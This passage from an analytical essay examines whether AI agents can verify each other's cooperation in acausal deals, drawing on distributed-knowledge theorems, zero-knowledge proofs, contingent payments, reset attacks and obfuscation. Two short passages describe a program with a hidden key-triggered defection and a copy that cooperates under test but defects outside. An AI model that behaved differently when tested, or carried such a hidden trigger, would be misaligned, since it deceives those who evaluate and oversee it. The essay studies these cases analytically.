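A certificate could replace the source code here. Suppose B sent A a hash and a proof that the program with that hash cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A could then take the second step of the argument without reading B's program. This would protect B's secrets, but the certificate would have to reach A, and A would still need a reason to believe that B runs that program.

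A can do without both the source code and the certificate only if it already knows B's program, for instance because the same factory built both agents with identical programs. A can then search for the proof itself, however far it is from B, but it cannot tell whether B has changed its program since.

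## What can be known without messages, and what a deal becomes with them

Proofs, sealed values and attestations all have to travel from B to A, for a reason that has little to do with cryptography. Chandy and Misra proved in *How processes learn* (1985) that if one computer in a network, B, does not know some fact, and another, A, later knows that B knows it, then a chain of messages must have run from B to A in between. The chain can pass through any number of third parties.

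### Histories that A cannot tell apart

In Chandy and Misra's model, computers, called processes, affect each other only through messages. A history is a finite list of events. In each event, one process sends a message, receives one, or takes an internal step, such as part of a calculation. A message can arrive only after a process has sent it, but it may take any length of time, and the processes share no clock.

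A knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible history that contains exactly the same events for A. Suppose B's makers install either a program that cooperates or one that defects, which counts as an event at B, and A then calculates for a year without hearing anything. A's events are the same in both possible histories, so A does not know which program B has.

The proof of the theorem generalises this example. Chandy and Misra leave out the step about chains, but it is short for two agents. It starts with a moment when B does not know the fact, and a later history in which no chain of messages has run from B to A since that moment.

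1. Strike out everything B did after that moment, and everything that depended on it: the arrival of B's messages, whatever the recipients did afterwards, and so on.
2. What remains is still a possible history. No message arrives without a sender, and each process has at most stopped early.
3. All of A's events survive, because an event at A would disappear only if a chain from B had reached it. A therefore cannot tell the shortened history from the full one.
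4. In the shortened history, B has got no further than the moment when it did not know the fact. Since A cannot rule this history out, A does not know that B knows the fact.

B always knows whether it has the cooperating program, so "A knows that B knows that B has the program" is equivalent to "A knows that B has the program". A can therefore know this only if a chain has run from B to A since the makers installed the program.

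Chandy and Misra also show that A can learn something about a fact that other processes control only by receiving a message, not by sending one or through an internal event. Thinking is an internal event, no matter how long A thinks or how fast its computer is.

### What A can know anyway

The theorem concerns facts that vary between possible histories. Chandy and Misra call a fact a constant if it is the same in every history, and every process knows every constant without receiving any messages. The fact that 83 times 97 is 8,051 is a constant, and so is the output of a given deterministic program on a given input.

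B's behaviour can be a constant too. In *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, Ben-Zvi and Moses give the example of Alice, who knows at ten in the evening, without hearing from Bob, that he is in bed, because he always goes to sleep by 9:30. In the same way, if B runs program *h* in every possible history, and A has the text of *h*, A can know what B will do. But if B can rewrite its program, then in some histories it has done so, and A can no longer be certain.

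Chandy and Misra also show that if two separate processes both know at every moment whether a fact holds, the fact must be a constant. A could therefore predict B perfectly, always knowing whether B had decided to cooperate, only if B's decision were the same in every history.

The model can represent a common past as a third process, a factory that sends each agent its program. A has received something from the factory, so it can know which program the factory sent to B. It cannot know that B received the program, let alone that B still runs it, because both depend on events at B.

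### When silence is informative

Chandy and Misra warn that most of their results do not carry over to models that include time. With clocks, an agent can sometimes learn from a message that does not arrive. In an example from Ben-Zvi and Moses, messages from Alice to Bob always arrive within a fixed time, and Alice has agreed to keep sending them until she learns a certain fact. When an expected message does not come, Bob knows that she has learned it. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with the observation that such "null messages" carry information.

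Ben-Zvi and Moses therefore allow each link in a chain to be either an ordinary message or a wait, on an existing channel, for as long as a message could take to arrive. They prove that Bob can know of an unpredictable event at Alice's end only if a chain of such links leads from her to him. The result must be limited to unpredictable events because a clock alone gives some knowledge of distant things. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives the example of someone who sees four o'clock on his own watch and so learns that another person's watch now shows four o'clock too.

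A can learn from silence only if a message could have reached it. Suppose a device inside B sends A an alarm if B rewrites its program, and nine alarms in ten get through. If B has not rewritten its program, A will hear nothing; if it has, A will hear nothing with probability 1/10. Silence therefore raises the odds that B has kept its program tenfold. Without a channel, A hears nothing in either case, so the odds don't change. The device must also be beyond B's control, because B would switch it off if it meant to cheat.

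A cannot be certain of anything from the silence of a single partner that might have crashed. According to *Silence* (2018), if up to *f* processes can crash, silence gives certainty only when more than *f* processes could have had the news.

### Mathematical truths and facts about B

Isolation restricts A far less in mathematics than in its dealings with B. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, observe that what a party can compute alone depends on its information and its computing power. In one example, Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a number he already has. She has given him no information in the technical sense, because the number determines its factors. But if the number is large, she has given him a result he could not have computed. In another, she sends him a random string. This is new information, but it gives him no computational advantage, because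 he could have generated a random string himself by tossing coins.

For example, A can factor 8,051 by trying the primes in order, and succeeds with the 23rd, which is 83. A message from B giving the factors would only save A those 23 divisions. But if B has secretly picked one of the two factors, 83 or 97, A cannot work out which one by any amount of calculation and needs a message from B to learn it.

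Chandy and Misra's definition of knowledge ignores the cost of computing. By that definition, A already knows the factors of every number, because they are constants. The claims that matter for a deal compare as follows:

| Claim | Can A settle it without messages? |
| --- | --- |
| 8,051 is 83 × 97 | Yes, after 23 divisions |
| Two large graphs are isomorphic | Yes, with enough computing time |
| Program *h* cooperates with A's program | Yes, if A has the text of *h* and *h* always finishes |
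| B runs *h* | Only if B runs *h* in every possible history |

### A deal needs a credence, not knowledge

Someone who believes in acausal deals can accept all of this and reply that A never needed to know what B would do, only to have a high enough credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Knowledge in Chandy and Misra's sense allows no exceptions, and even a live zero-knowledge proof falls short of it, because B might have guessed all 20 coin flips. Ordinary deals also go ahead without common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chandy and Misra prove that processes in their model can never gain common knowledge, yet people do business by post.

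*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives this reply some mathematical support. In its example, Alice and Bob want to act together. Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 0.1 probability of being lost, and then acts regardless of what he reports back. Bob acts if he receives at least one message, so when Alice acts, he does too with a probability of 0.99. In about 0.9 per cent of cases, Alice hears from Bob that neither message arrived, and she acts although she is certain that he will not. Her rule still meets a target of Bob acting in at least 95 per cent of the cases where she does.

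Their main theorem is that an agent's credence in a condition it cares about, averaged over the moments when it acts, equals the probability that the condition holds at those moments. The theorem requires an independence assumption, which they expect to hold in most practical cases. If B cooperates on 90 per cent of the occasions when A does, A's credence that B cooperates averages 90 per cent on those occasions. The model draws the agents' initial states at random, and these states can be correlated, so A's credence may come from a common past instead of from messages. The theorem does not settle whether A should count its own choice as evidence when deciding what to do.

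A common past can make that evidence strong. Suppose a factory builds agents in pairs. In 80 per cent of pairs, it gives both agents the same disposition, which is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. In the rest, it draws each agent's disposition independently with the same even odds. B then cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if A cooperates, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if A defects. With the payoffs of the running example, A's expected payoff given its choice is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for cooperating and 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4 for defecting. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, but cooperating is clearly better for anyone who counts A's choice as evidence, even though no message has passed between the agents.

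In general, write *s* for the common past, *a* for A's choice and *b* for B's. Without a channel in either direction, and if the only link between the agents is *s*, the two choices are independent once *s* is given. Therefore

P(*b* | *a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*b* | *s*) · P(*s* | *a*).

A's choice is evidence about *s*, and *s* is evidence about B's choice. This is compatible with Chandy and Misra's theorem, because A only revises its view of the past that shaped both agents and does not come to know of any event at B. But if A knew *s* completely and had already worked out everything that follows from it, its own choice would give it no further evidence about B.

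A also cannot learn from a common past what B has done since. Suppose that, with probability *r*, an agent in B's position rewrites itself after leaving the factory and always defects from then on. The two probabilities then fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.9(1 − *r*) and 0.1(1 − *r*). If A can estimate *r*, it can allow for this, and cooperating remains the better choice until *r* reaches about 57 per cent.

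At *r* = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.35 for A and defecting 1.2. Now suppose a sound proof, together with an attestation, could show A whether B had rewritten itself, without changing how B behaved. A would cooperate with an unchanged B, which is worth 2.7, and defect against a changed one, which is worth 1. The average is 1.85, half a point more than A can get without this information. A could use cryptography to gain that half point only if there were a channel from B.

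Without a causal channel from B to A, A's credence about B still rests only on their common past, because A would hold the same strings whether or not B had changed. A signed certificate from the factory might make A surer of what the factory installed in B. In that case, the factory is the prover and has a channel to A, and the certificate supports a belief about *s*.

A does not benefit from the soundness of B's proof unless it checks that proof. A could write a proof about its own program and take this as evidence that B, being similar, has written one too. This may well be good evidence that B's proof exists, but it rests on the same similarity that already gave A its credence that B cooperates. A would be just as confident if B had changed its program and could no longer write a valid proof.

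### A Sudoku solution for a tenth of a bitcoin

Once agents can exchange messages, the same tools can secure a deal between strangers. Gregory Maxwell describes buying the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin from Sean Bowe, a member of the team behind the cryptocurrency Zcash (Bitcoin Core, 2016). They made the trade live for a conference in Barbados, with Maxwell taking part from California.

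A sale like this has the shape of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the solution, and if the seller reveals it first, the buyer can keep the money. Maxwell's protocol, a zero-knowledge contingent payment, goes like this:

1. The buyer writes a program that checks whether a grid solves the puzzle. He also generates the setup string for the proof system and sends it to the seller. The deal is causal from this message on, since the seller's proof will depend on what the buyer sent. Nothing yet binds either of them.
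2. The seller encrypts the solution with a random key *k* and computes *y*, the hash of *k*. He sends the buyer the encrypted solution, *y* and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the encrypted text contains a valid solution and that *y* is the hash of the key that decrypts it. The buyer's assurance comes from this message, and the soundness of the proof protects him.
3. The buyer posts a payment on the Bitcoin network. The seller can collect it only by publishing a string whose hash is *y*, along with his own signature. If he hasn't done so after 100 more blocks, somewhat less than a day at Bitcoin's usual pace, the buyer can take the money back. The payment is a strategic commitment, and the network enforces it.
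4. The seller publishes *k* and collects the money. The buyer reads *k* from the public record and decrypts the solution.

The sale needs both the proof and the conditional payment. If the buyer had only the proof, he would know that the seller had the solution but would have to pay with no guarantee of receiving it, and if he had only the conditional payment, he might buy a key that decrypts nonsense. With both in place, the seller can't collect without handing over the key. The seller must publish *k* before the deadline, because after that the buyer could learn the key and still reclaim the money.

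The seller's proof took only about 20 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took a few milliseconds. One limitation Maxwell lists is that a buyer cannot broadcast an offer for any interested seller to take up, because the two sides have to exchange messages first.

Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues point out in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* that two parties cannot exchange digital goods fairly without a trusted third party, and that the blockchain fills this role. A and B would need a network that both could reach, and even then the method suits only some bargains. It works for a Sudoku solution because the seller only has to publish a string, which the network can check against a hash. It would not work if B owed physical work, which B cannot deliver by publishing a key.

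### Why the buyer should not make the setup

The proof system needed a properly generated string. Maxwell reasoned that the buyer could generate it, since the buyer was the one who had to be convinced. This protects the buyer from false proofs but puts the seller at risk, because whoever makes the string may be able to break the proof's secrecy.

Campanelli and colleagues wrote a program for a dishonest buyer that sends the seller a doctored string. They ran it against Bowe's unmodified seller code and learned the value of a Sudoku cell without paying. Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* explains that the seller's code did not check whether the string had the right algebraic structure or whether certain elements were non-zero. According to Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments*, the attack affects only the version in which the buyer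 makes the setup, not Maxwell's original 2011 proposal.

Buyer and seller could instead generate the string together, using a protocol that protects each from the other, but this takes further messages in both directions. It would take less work for the seller to run a few simple checks on the string, but these guarantee only that the proof hides which of several possible solutions the seller has. A proper Sudoku has just one solution, so this guarantee would not keep the solution secret.

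Campanelli and colleagues also noticed that the protocol fails when the buyer is paying for assurance, which is what A wants from B. Their example is a storage company that charges customers for a proof that it still has their files. Under Maxwell's protocol, the company would first send a zero-knowledge proof that it has such a proof. The customer would then know that the files are safe and could leave without paying. B would have the same problem if it tried to sell A a proof that its program cooperates.

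In their solution, the seller publishes a hash *y* and proves that if it has done the service, it knows the string behind *y*, and if it has not, it almost certainly doesn't. The proof doesn't tell the customer which is the case. The customer then posts a payment that the seller can collect only by publishing the string, so when the seller collects, the customer learns that the files are safe. Campanelli and colleagues thought that the simple checks on the setup string would be enough for this protocol, but Fuchsbauer (2019) showed in *WI Is Not Enough* that their efficient repairs are also flawed. These payments still require trust, though *WI Is Not Enough* notes that the parties have to trust the currency system instead of a third party.

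### Committing to rules that stay hidden

B might want to bind itself to a whole policy without revealing it. Economists study a similar problem with mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reports into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a sale. A seller normally commits to a mechanism by announcing it, but the announcement can reveal the seller's costs. The poet Goethe once tried to avoid this by leaving a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer while his publisher made an offer, but the lawyer told the publisher the price.

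Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, replace the lawyer with cryptography. Their general protocol has three messages:

1. The seller sends a cryptographic commitment to the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden rules have the promised properties. The usual ones are that nobody loses by taking part and that nobody gains by lying.
2. The buyer reports how much the item is worth to them.
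3. The seller announces the outcome, with a proof that the committed rules produce it from that report.

Their simplest example is a hidden price, using the toy numbers from Pedersen's scheme, which are the bases 4 and 9 and the modulus 23. Prices run from 0 to 7, and the seller picks 5, which is 101 in binary. For each binary digit, the seller draws a secret exponent, raises 9 to it if the digit is 1 or 4 if it is 0, and takes the remainder after division by 23. With the exponents 5, 3 and 2, the seller sends 8, 18 and 12. Each of these numbers is a power of both bases, so the buyer learns nothing about the price from them. To change a digit later, the seller would need the exponent for the other base, which is infeasible to find when the numbers are large.

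If the buyer reports a value of 6, the sale goes ahead, and the seller reveals the price and the exponents for the buyer to check. If the buyer reports 4, there is no sale, and the seller has to show that the price is at least 5 without revealing it. Written as three binary digits, the prices from 5 to 7 are exactly those with a 1 in first place and another 1 in second or third place. The seller proves in zero knowledge that it knows an exponent that turns 9 into 8, and one that turns 9 into either 18 or 12. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

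In this example, the buyer must also send a random challenge during the proof. The more elaborate construction for general mechanisms avoids this, so the seller can send each proof as part of a single message. Canetti and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for any mechanism, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard and with a small probability of failure. As in Pedersen's scheme, the seller must not have chosen the bases itself.

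Canetti and colleagues say that their cryptographic commitment implements a commitment in the game theorist's sense, meaning that if the seller breaks the rules, this becomes "publicly known and hence punishable". The proofs make the violation known, but someone else has to punish it, such as a court or customers who buy elsewhere.

In a deal between A and B, B's hidden rule might be "cooperate if A does". B would send A the sealed rule and a proof of its form, and A would report its move. B would then report its own move, with a proof that the rule had produced it. That proof would show that B's reported move follows from the rule but, like a sealed "cooperate", would not bind B to make that move.

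## When one agent runs a copy of the other

In every case so far, B has had to send the proof to A. Emulation seems to avoid this. If A has B's program, A could run a copy of B on its own hardware, act as the verifier and get a proof from the copy, even though A cannot reach the original B and receives nothing from it.

### The emulation dilemma

Suppose the factory that built both agents left A an exact copy of B's program, including B's secrets. A plays 20 rounds of the graph protocol against the copy, with fresh coin flips, and the copy passes them all. These rounds are genuine because the copy has φ and answers in the proper order, whereas a simulator has no witness and has to work backwards. A can therefore be almost certain that the copy holds φ. But the copy is in A's memory, so A could have read φ before the first round.

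A can likewise check a claim about cooperation by giving the copy A's program as input and watching what it does. A proof that the output is "cooperate" would take far longer to produce than the output itself and would hide a program that A already has.

The copy might still save A some thinking. If B has found a long mathematical proof that its program cooperates with a class of opponents, A may find that proof in the copy's memory instead of searching for it. An ordinary proof is enough for this, since nothing needs to be hidden.

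If A lacks B's secret, it can still run the parts of B's program it has, but it can't produce B's proof of knowing the secret. If it could, anyone with the same information could impersonate B, and the proof would not show knowledge of the secret. So either A already has the secret that the proof would hide, or it can't make the proof. This is an inference from how the proofs work, not a published theorem, and it is less obvious when A has only part of what makes up B.

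### Code without the key

A might know B's program but not a key that B generated at random after it was built. If B uses the key only to sign messages, A can run the program with a made-up key and see the move B would make, so A doesn't need a proof.

If the move depends on the key, A can try many keys. LessWrong's description of agents running each other "perhaps probabilistically" allows for this kind of emulation. Suppose A tries 1,000 made-up keys, and the copy cooperates with 930 of them when A's program cooperates and with 40 when A's program defects. For an agent that counts its own choice as evidence, cooperating is worth 3 × 0.93 = 2.79, and defecting is worth 5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.96 = 1.16.

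This works only if B's program treats the real key the same way as the made-up ones. The program could contain a hash of the real key and an instruction to defect whenever the key it is given has that hash. All 1,000 test runs would then end in cooperation, but the original would defect. A could spot the instruction by reading the code, but not by running it with made-up keys.

The original B could settle the matter with a zero-knowledge proof that its program cooperates when it runs with the real key, without revealing the key. Here A would learn something new from the proof, but A can't get the proof from a copy that has the wrong key.

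### A rough model of B

A nearly correct model of B may predict B's moves well and still be useless for making B's proofs. Schnorr's protocol shows why, using the toy numbers from Pedersen's commitment scheme. The base *g* is 4, and each power is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so the powers repeat every 11 exponents. B's secret exponent *u* is 7, so its public number *y* is the remainder of 4<sup>7</sup>, which is 8.

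In a live run, B draws *w* = 4 and sends *a* = 4<sup>4</sup> mod 23 = 3. If the challenge is 3, B answers (4 + 3 · 7) mod 11 = 3. The verifier computes 4<sup>3</sup> mod 23 and 3 · 8<sup>3</sup> mod 23. Both equal 18, so B passes.

Suppose A's model of B has the secret as 6 instead of 7. With the same *w* and the same challenge, the model's response is 4 + 3 · 6 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 0. The verifier gets 4<sup>0</sup> = 1 instead of 18, and the proof fails. An error of one in the secret is as bad as any larger error. But a forecast of B's move can still be right despite many small mistakes about B, because most of them don't change the move.

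Some decisions, however, are as sensitive to small changes as cryptographic keys are. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will not cooperate with one that differs by a single character, and a rough model could easily miss this.

Exact emulation never finishes if A and B each decide by running the other's program, because each run starts another inside it. One program can prevent this by cooperating without running the other in a small random fraction of cases, so that the chain eventually ends.

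### A small program that both agents consult

In a different proposal, neither agent has to emulate the other, which matters if both are enormous. A and B each work out the same small program, a kind of contract, and let it control some narrow part of what they do. Since 23 + 17 is 40 wherever anyone adds it, the contract gives the same output in both places if both agents give it the same input.

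A can run the contract, so it doesn't need a proof of what the contract outputs. However, A can't compute whether B obeys the contract. A sceptic would say that B might just as well disobey it and think A had wasted its resources.

Defenders of the idea reply that the contract doesn't need information about any particular partner. It can evaluate the whole class of agents that might consult it, and take effect only if enough of them are likely to obey. This is a sensible design, but it relies on an uncertain estimate of how likely those agents are to obey. Suppose the contract requires both agents to cooperate. A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *f* if A obeys, and with probability 0.2 if A ignores the contract and defects. A's expected payoff is 3*f* from obeying and 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8 from defecting, so obeying is better only if *f* is above 0.6. A could use cryptography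 to verify which program B consults, but only if B sends a message. Without one, A has to estimate *f* from what it knows about how agents like B arise.

### A guest that the host can rewind

Once the copy of B is running, A writes its inputs and reads its outputs, so they can talk through a causal channel in each direction. The original B isn't part of this conversation. A could have built the copy from its own knowledge, or B could have sent it as a delegate.

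In principle, the host and guest can now use all the tools from the earlier sections. But those tools assume that each party can keep secrets and remember what has happened, and the host can save the guest's state, let the guest run, and restore the saved state repeatedly.

Suppose the guest holds B's secret exponent, 7, and A can restart the guest but can't see inside it. The guest has drawn *w* = 4 and sent *a* = 3.

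1. A saves the guest's state and sends the challenge 3. The guest answers 4 + 3 · 7, which leaves 3.
2. A restores the saved state. The guest again has *w* = 4 and doesn't remember the first challenge.
3. A sends the challenge 5. The guest answers 4 + 5 · 7 = 39, which leaves 6.
4. A subtracts one answer from the other. The 4 cancels out, and A gets (6 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 3/2, which is 7 modulo 11 because 2 · 7 leaves 3.

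The guest followed the protocol both times, and A now has the guest's secret. In the graph protocol, the host could use the same method to get both answers for one scrambled graph and compute φ.

*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) describes how someone might do this to a smart card. Secure hardware may keep a thief from reading the card, but the thief can return it to its initial state by disconnecting and reconnecting the battery. The paper also explains why every proof of knowledge has this weakness. By definition, a prover "knows" a secret if an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, can get the secret out of the prover by running and resetting it. A host that can reset its guest can therefore run the extractor and get the secret.

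A guest might try to keep a memory somewhere the host can't reset. *Time-Traveling Simulators Using Blockchains and Their Applications*, by Goyal, Raizes and Soni, discusses provers that record what has happened on a public blockchain. Anyone who rewinds such a prover must also show it a forged branch of the chain. If the guest answered only the first challenge posted for its session, for instance, A would need a branch in which the 5 came first.

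Forging blocks takes a great deal of computing, and Goyal and colleagues assume that an attacker can't get far ahead of the honest participants in a given time. But a guest has no clock, so A can pause it for as long as the forging takes without the guest noticing. The ledger makes rewinding harder, but a host as powerful as those in the thought experiments could probably still do it.

### Proofs that survive a restart

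Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, asked whether a proof can stay zero-knowledge when the prover must reuse its coin flips. Their definition lets the verifier restart the prover many times, or clone it and question the clones in any order, using one clone's answers to choose what to ask another. The clones can't detect each other or tell that they have been cloned. The verifier must still learn only that the claim is true.

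No earlier zero-knowledge protocol met this standard. In the standard proof that a graph has a three-colouring, the prover shuffles the colours, commits to the colour of every vertex, and reveals the two colours at the ends of an edge the verifier picks. If the prover reshuffles each round, the verifier sees only two different colours each time. A restarted prover repeats the same shuffle, so the verifier can learn the whole colouring by picking a different edge after each restart. The number of restarts needed grows only in proportion to the number of vertices.

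The remedy is to make the guest's randomness depend on the host's challenge. The host first sends a cryptographic commitment to its challenge. The guest feeds that commitment into a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn inputs into random-looking outputs, and uses the result as *w*. The exchange then proceeds as usual.

In the toy example, when the host seals the challenge 3, the guest gets *w* = 4 and answers 3 as before. The host then restarts the guest and seals a 5. The function gives a different *w* for this new sealed number, say 9, so the guest answers 9 + 5 · 7 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 0. The host's formula now gives (0 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 4, which is wrong. The two answers involve three unknowns, the secret and two values of *w*, so the answers alone fit every possible secret. If the host seals the 3 again in the same way, it gets the old answer. It could learn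 the secret by opening one sealed number as both 3 and 5, but this would break the binding property of the commitment.

Canetti and colleagues prove that resettable zero-knowledge proofs exist for every problem in NP, if no efficient algorithm can find discrete logarithms, which are exponents like the 7 above. The number of rounds in their proofs grows with the size of the problem. Barak and colleagues show in *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* that a fixed number of rounds is not enough for resettable zero-knowledge if the verifier sends only random strings, except for problems in BPP.

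These protocols prove that a claim is true, but not that the guest knows the secret that proves it. Under the standard definition, a resettable zero-knowledge proof of knowledge is possible only if anyone could find the secret without help. Bellare and colleagues show that the guest can still identify itself safely, for example by signing documents that the host chooses, with a method that always gives the same signature for the same document. The host then learns nothing from restarting the guest that it couldn't learn by sending more documents.

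Protecting the key doesn't prevent the host from using it. If C asks A to prove that it is B, A can pass C's questions to the guest and pass the answers back. Under Bellare and colleagues' definition, someone who only relays messages hasn't broken the protocol. The relaying would still matter to B, since the guest could end up convincing strangers that A is B.

### When the guest is the verifier

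When the host is proving something to the guest, it can cheat in the graph protocol if it can restart the guest and the guest reuses its coins. The host guesses the first challenge and prepares a graph to fit. If the guess is wrong, the host has still seen the challenge, so it restarts the guest and prepares a graph that fits. To pass 20 rounds, the host needs at most 20 restarts, and about ten on average. Without restarts, it would have about one chance in a million of passing.

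The guest could compute each coin flip by applying a pseudorandom function to everything it has received so far. If it still sends one flip at a time, this hardly helps, because the host can try new scrambled graphs until one produces the flip it prepared for, as quickly as the simulator does. If the guest receives all the graphs together and computes all the flips at once, the host has to retry the whole set until every flip matches, as a cheating prover must against a Fiat–Shamir proof. With enough graphs, this becomes infeasible.

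That version is no longer known to be zero-knowledge. Many simulators work by feeding messages to the verifier and rewinding it when a guess turns out wrong. A cheating host can do the same to its guest, so if a simulator of this kind could produce accepted transcripts for a false claim, the host could use it to get that claim accepted. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proves that a protocol can have both resettable soundness and a simulator of this kind only for problems in BPP.

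The paper's own protocols instead use simulators that work with the text of the verifier's program. Such protocols exist for every problem in NP if there are collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same hash. However, these protocols are only arguments, which means they are sound only against a host with limited computing power. Resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs, which must hold against a host with unlimited power, are possible only for problems in P/poly, roughly those that an efficient algorithm could solve with a fixed hint for each input length.

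Later work combined the two kinds of protection. In *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues construct arguments for every problem in NP that protect both sides even if either can reset the other. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Protocol | Which party the other may restart | What still holds | Assumption |
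| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resettable zero-knowledge proof | Prover | The prover's secret stays hidden | Discrete logarithms are hard to find |
| Resettably sound zero-knowledge argument | Verifier | Efficient cheats can't get a false claim accepted | Collision-resistant hash functions exist |
| Simultaneously resettable argument | Either | Both of the above | One-way functions exist |

A guest that only wants to know whether two graphs are isomorphic can simply ask the host for the isomorphism φ. Checking φ takes no coin flips, so restarts don't help the host cheat. The host loses little by revealing φ if it can delete the guest afterwards.

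### Reading the memory and changing the verdict

All these protocols treat the guest as a closed box that the host can restart but not open. The owner of an ordinary computer has much more control. If A can read the guest's memory, it can copy the 7 without asking any questions. It can also copy the key of the pseudorandom function and predict every coin flip that a guest acting as verifier will make.

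The host can also write to the guest's memory. When the guest concludes "reject", the host can change the result to "accept" and let the guest continue. No protocol can prevent this, because the guest would have to run any additional check on the same machine. A guest that finds "accept" in its memory therefore has good evidence for the claim only if it has reason to think that the host doesn't tamper. If a dishonest host would write "accept" whether the claim was true or false, the guest is relying on the host's honesty rather than on the soundness of the proof.

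If the host leaves the guest's memory alone, the guest can check a mathematical proof. It can also ask for a string whose hash begins with 40 zero bits. Finding one takes about a trillion attempts, so a correct answer shows that someone has done the work or was very lucky. But the guest can't tell how fast the host's computers are, because the host may have paused it while they worked. Nor can it tell how many copies of itself are running, or whether this is its first conversation. Above all, it can't see the move A makes outside. A can show the guest a proof about program *h*, but the guest can't verify that A runs *h*.

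A can find out much more about the guest. Because A controls the hardware, it can check that the program makes the guest's move and that nothing overrides that move. It can also try the program on thousands of opponents, though a claim about every opponent still needs a mathematical proof.

The copy of B that A runs may also behave differently if it can tell that it is a copy. A policy of "cooperate under test, defect outside" requires some input that A can't reproduce, such as a signed message from B's makers. If the copy receives exactly the same inputs and random bits as the original would, it makes the same move.

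### Sealing the guest

B could try to protect a delegate with fully homomorphic encryption, which would let A run it without being able to read its program, memory or output. Rewinding the delegate would only give A more encrypted text. A could still delete the delegate or feed it false inputs, because keeping a computation secret doesn't ensure that the host carries it out correctly.

A can't read the guest's move either, because a key that decrypted the move would also decrypt the secrets. Someone else has to hold the key and decide what to release. *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, which is about programs that run on computers their owners don't control, concludes that computing with encrypted programs works only if the program's sender alone learns the result. If the host is to get some output, the method needs at least a minimally trusted third party. Here, the key holder would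 be either the original B or a third party that both A and B could reach. In an acausal deal, A can't reach the original B, and the third party would have to be on A's side of the gap, so B would have to rely on a prediction that it was honest.

Obfuscation removes the need for a key holder. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same way but its code is supposed to be impossible to understand. If the factory left A an obfuscated copy of B, A could run the copy, see its moves and receive its proofs, but could not extract the secret.

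This is an exception to the emulation dilemma stated above. A would in some sense hold the secret, but not in a form it could use, so it could learn something new from the copy's proof. For example, the proof could show that the copy cooperates with every opponent of a certain kind, which A could not establish by trying them one at a time. But the proof would still be about the program that A received from the factory, and the factory could have sent the same proof with the program.

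Obfuscation also has limits. Ideally, the text would reveal nothing that A couldn't learn by running the program, but cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The usual counterexample is a program that contains two long random strings, a question and its answer. It gives the answer when it receives the question, and it reveals a secret when it receives another program that would answer the question the same way. Anyone who has its text, however scrambled, can get the secret by feeding the program to itself, while someone who can only send it inputs would have to guess one of the strings. The counterexample is artificial, but an agent that reveals its secrets to anything that behaves like itself has a similar weakness.

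Weaker obfuscators may be possible for all programs, though known constructions are far too slow for a whole agent. Even a perfect obfuscator would leave the guest's behaviour exposed. As with the test on an encrypted program, A could find the smallest threat that would make the guest give in, and could restart the guest after each question so that it wouldn't remember being asked.

### From the copy to the original

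All interaction between the host and its guest is causal. If B sent the guest, there was also a channel from B to A at the time, and if A sends back the guest's encrypted results, there is one from A to B. If A built the guest from its own knowledge of the factory's designs, there is no channel between A and the original. The guest may negotiate, sign an agreement and prove that it will keep it, but the original learns none of this and does its part only if its own reasoning leads it to.

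A's conclusions about the original are therefore only as reliable as the copy. Suppose the copy's move matches the original's in 95 per cent of cases, whether the original would cooperate or defect. The copy cooperates and gives a proof with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If A thought beforehand that the original was as likely to cooperate as to defect, it should be 95 per cent confident of cooperation. If A initially thought cooperation was 10 per cent likely, the figure is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 68 per cent. A better proof would barely change either number, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the copy matches the original.

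A more accurate copy of B would help, and A could make one by studying the factory's records more closely or modeling B's hardware in more detail. But neither method would reveal a key B has drawn or a change B has made to itself since leaving the factory.

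## Agents that meet later or can send in one direction only

A could find out what the original B has done since leaving the factory if the two eventually met. If they cannot communicate now but each thinks they may meet in about a thousand years, each could do its part now, keep a sealed record of what it did, and open the record when they meet. This is probably the most promising use left for cryptography, although the meeting is a delayed causal channel, so the deal is no longer strictly acausal. They meet only after both have acted, so A cannot use B's record to decide whether to do its part, only to decide how to treat B afterwards.

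### What the record can show

Suppose B keeps a log and signs each entry with a secret key. At the meeting, A could use methods that Garfinkel describes to check the following:

- **Which value B recorded.** If an entry doesn't match the hash that B handed over first, someone has changed it. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents on Twitter before releasing the documents, and in at least one case the two did not match.
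- **Which key signed it.** Anyone with B's public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.
- **In what order the entries stand.** Each block of the log contains a hash of the block before it, so B can't remove or insert a block without changing all the later ones.

A signature identifies a key, not an agent. A must have learned B's public key from somewhere, such as the factory, and can't tell whether B has lent the secret key to someone else.

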